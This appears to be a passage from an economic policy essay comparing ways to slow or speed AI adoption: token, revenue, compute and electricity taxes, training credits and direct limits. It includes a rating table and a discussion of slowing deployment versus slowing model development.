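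Any such tax must also define what it covers. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked, "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Tokens have no standard size, so a company could make each one longer and sell fewer of them. Casar explained in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that taxing the higher of two measures would prevent this. But revenue can be ambiguous too. If an office software subscription costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller has a reason to claim that the assistant accounts for only $2 of the price.

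Companies can also avoid a tax by moving the activity abroad. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) warns that a tax on computing power would drive investment out of the country and slow productivity growth. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) instead propose, in *Position*, taxing AI at the point of sale. An American insurer would then pay the same tax whether its model ran in Ohio or Ireland.

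A tax at the point of sale would still miss some uses. An insurer could send its claims to a foreign contractor that used untaxed AI and returned only the finished work. The insurer could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, so that nobody sold it any tokens. Cuban would exempt such use. Under Casar's bill, the insurer would pay if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Tax officials would have to decide whether a firm that left a vacancy unfilled had used AI to replace the worker or just had fewer customers.

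Electricity is easier to measure, and Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with a capacity of more than one megawatt. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $88 million. That is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build and equip such a facility, so the tax would do more to raise money than to slow construction.

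### Helping firms adopt AI, or limiting it directly

Governments that want AI to spread faster can address the obstacles firms report, above all a lack of skills. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a tax credit for 30% of a company's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year. The credit could make AI agents worthwhile for some firms. The firm in the earlier example would lose $5,000 a year by replacing $100,000 of labor with an agent, but if $20,000 of its costs were for eligible training, the credit would save it $6,000.

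The credit would also pay for training that companies would have bought anyway, and firms could relabel ordinary computer courses to qualify. Loss-making firms might have to wait for the money. A small firm with little tax to pay might gain more from a grant or free technical advice.

Governments can help firms adopt new technology without helping them replace workers. Braun cites research by Hirvonen and colleagues, who found that firms used a Finnish technology subsidy to make new kinds of products rather than to cut staff. Castro and Kim (2026), in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, argue that South Korea should likewise help firms adopt AI and help workers change jobs, without making AI more expensive to use. This would address some of the concerns behind an AI tax, but it wouldn't satisfy people who want more time to adjust.

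A direct limit can slow AI deployment more reliably than a tax. A government could cap the computing power used to train a model, require safety tests before release, or forbid AI to make certain decisions without a person. A company that fears losing its whole business to a rival might pay a 20% computing tax and carry on, but an enforceable cap would stop it. However, limits can block valuable uses along with harmful ones. They also require inspection and clear definitions, and companies may move to countries without such limits.

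### Comparing the instruments

The ratings below are judgments, because no study has measured how any of these instruments affects the use of today's AI. "Fast" means within about a year.

| Instrument | Effect on the pace of AI | Speed | Precision | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Small, unless credit dries up | Slow | Very low | Less housing and fewer jobs |
| Lower minimum wage | Very small | Uncertain | Low | Lower pay for the poorest workers |
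| General payroll tax cut | Small | Uncertain | Low | Lost tax revenue |
| Wage subsidy for exposed jobs | Moderate at a high rate | Fast | Fairly high | High cost per job saved |
| No full deduction for data centers | Small to moderate, on construction | One to three years | Moderate | Some construction may move abroad |
| Tax of a few percent on AI use | Very small | Fast | Fairly high | Higher prices for useful AI as well |
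| High tax on AI use | Possibly large | Fast | Fairly high | Avoidance and lost productivity |
| High tax on training compute | Uncertain, on new models | Uncertain | Fairly high | Training may move abroad |
| Training credits and advice | Moderate increase | One to three years | Fairly high | Money for training firms would have done anyway |
| Enforced direct limits | Potentially large | Fast | High if well defined | Lost benefits and costly inspection |

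Ordinary economic policy is a poor way to slow AI deployment, because the usual changes to wages, taxes and interest rates are small compared with the fall in AI prices. A change large enough to matter would have to target AI or the jobs it threatens. Speeding up deployment is easier in one respect, because many firms can already afford a model but lack the skills to use it, and governments can help them gain those skills without changing the price of labor or capital for everybody else.

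### Slowing deployment or slowing stronger models

Slowing AI deployment means that firms use existing models for less work, while slowing development means that AI companies take longer to build stronger ones. A government worried about sudden job losses mostly wants slower deployment, so that workers have time to retrain or retire. If it is worried that a future model could help build weapons or escape human control, it wants slower development, because such a model could be dangerous before any customer uses it.

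A policy can slow AI deployment while barely affecting the development of better models, or the reverse. A wage subsidy might keep claims clerks in their jobs, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from training its next model. Gordon and Patel note that a tax on the computing power used for training discourages developing better models, while a token tax falls on the people who use them. Even if a training tax stopped all progress tomorrow, firms would still have years of work left fitting today's models into their business.

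A token tax could speed up development for a while. Suppose an AI company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% to train new models. If a tax reduces customers' use by a quarter, the company needs only 45% of its chips to serve them. It can rent out the other 15%, switch them off, or use them for training, which would raise training's share to 55%. A company that already owns its chips and fears its rivals is more likely to choose training at first. Over several years, however, lower sales would leave it with less money for new chips, so the tax could eventually slow development.
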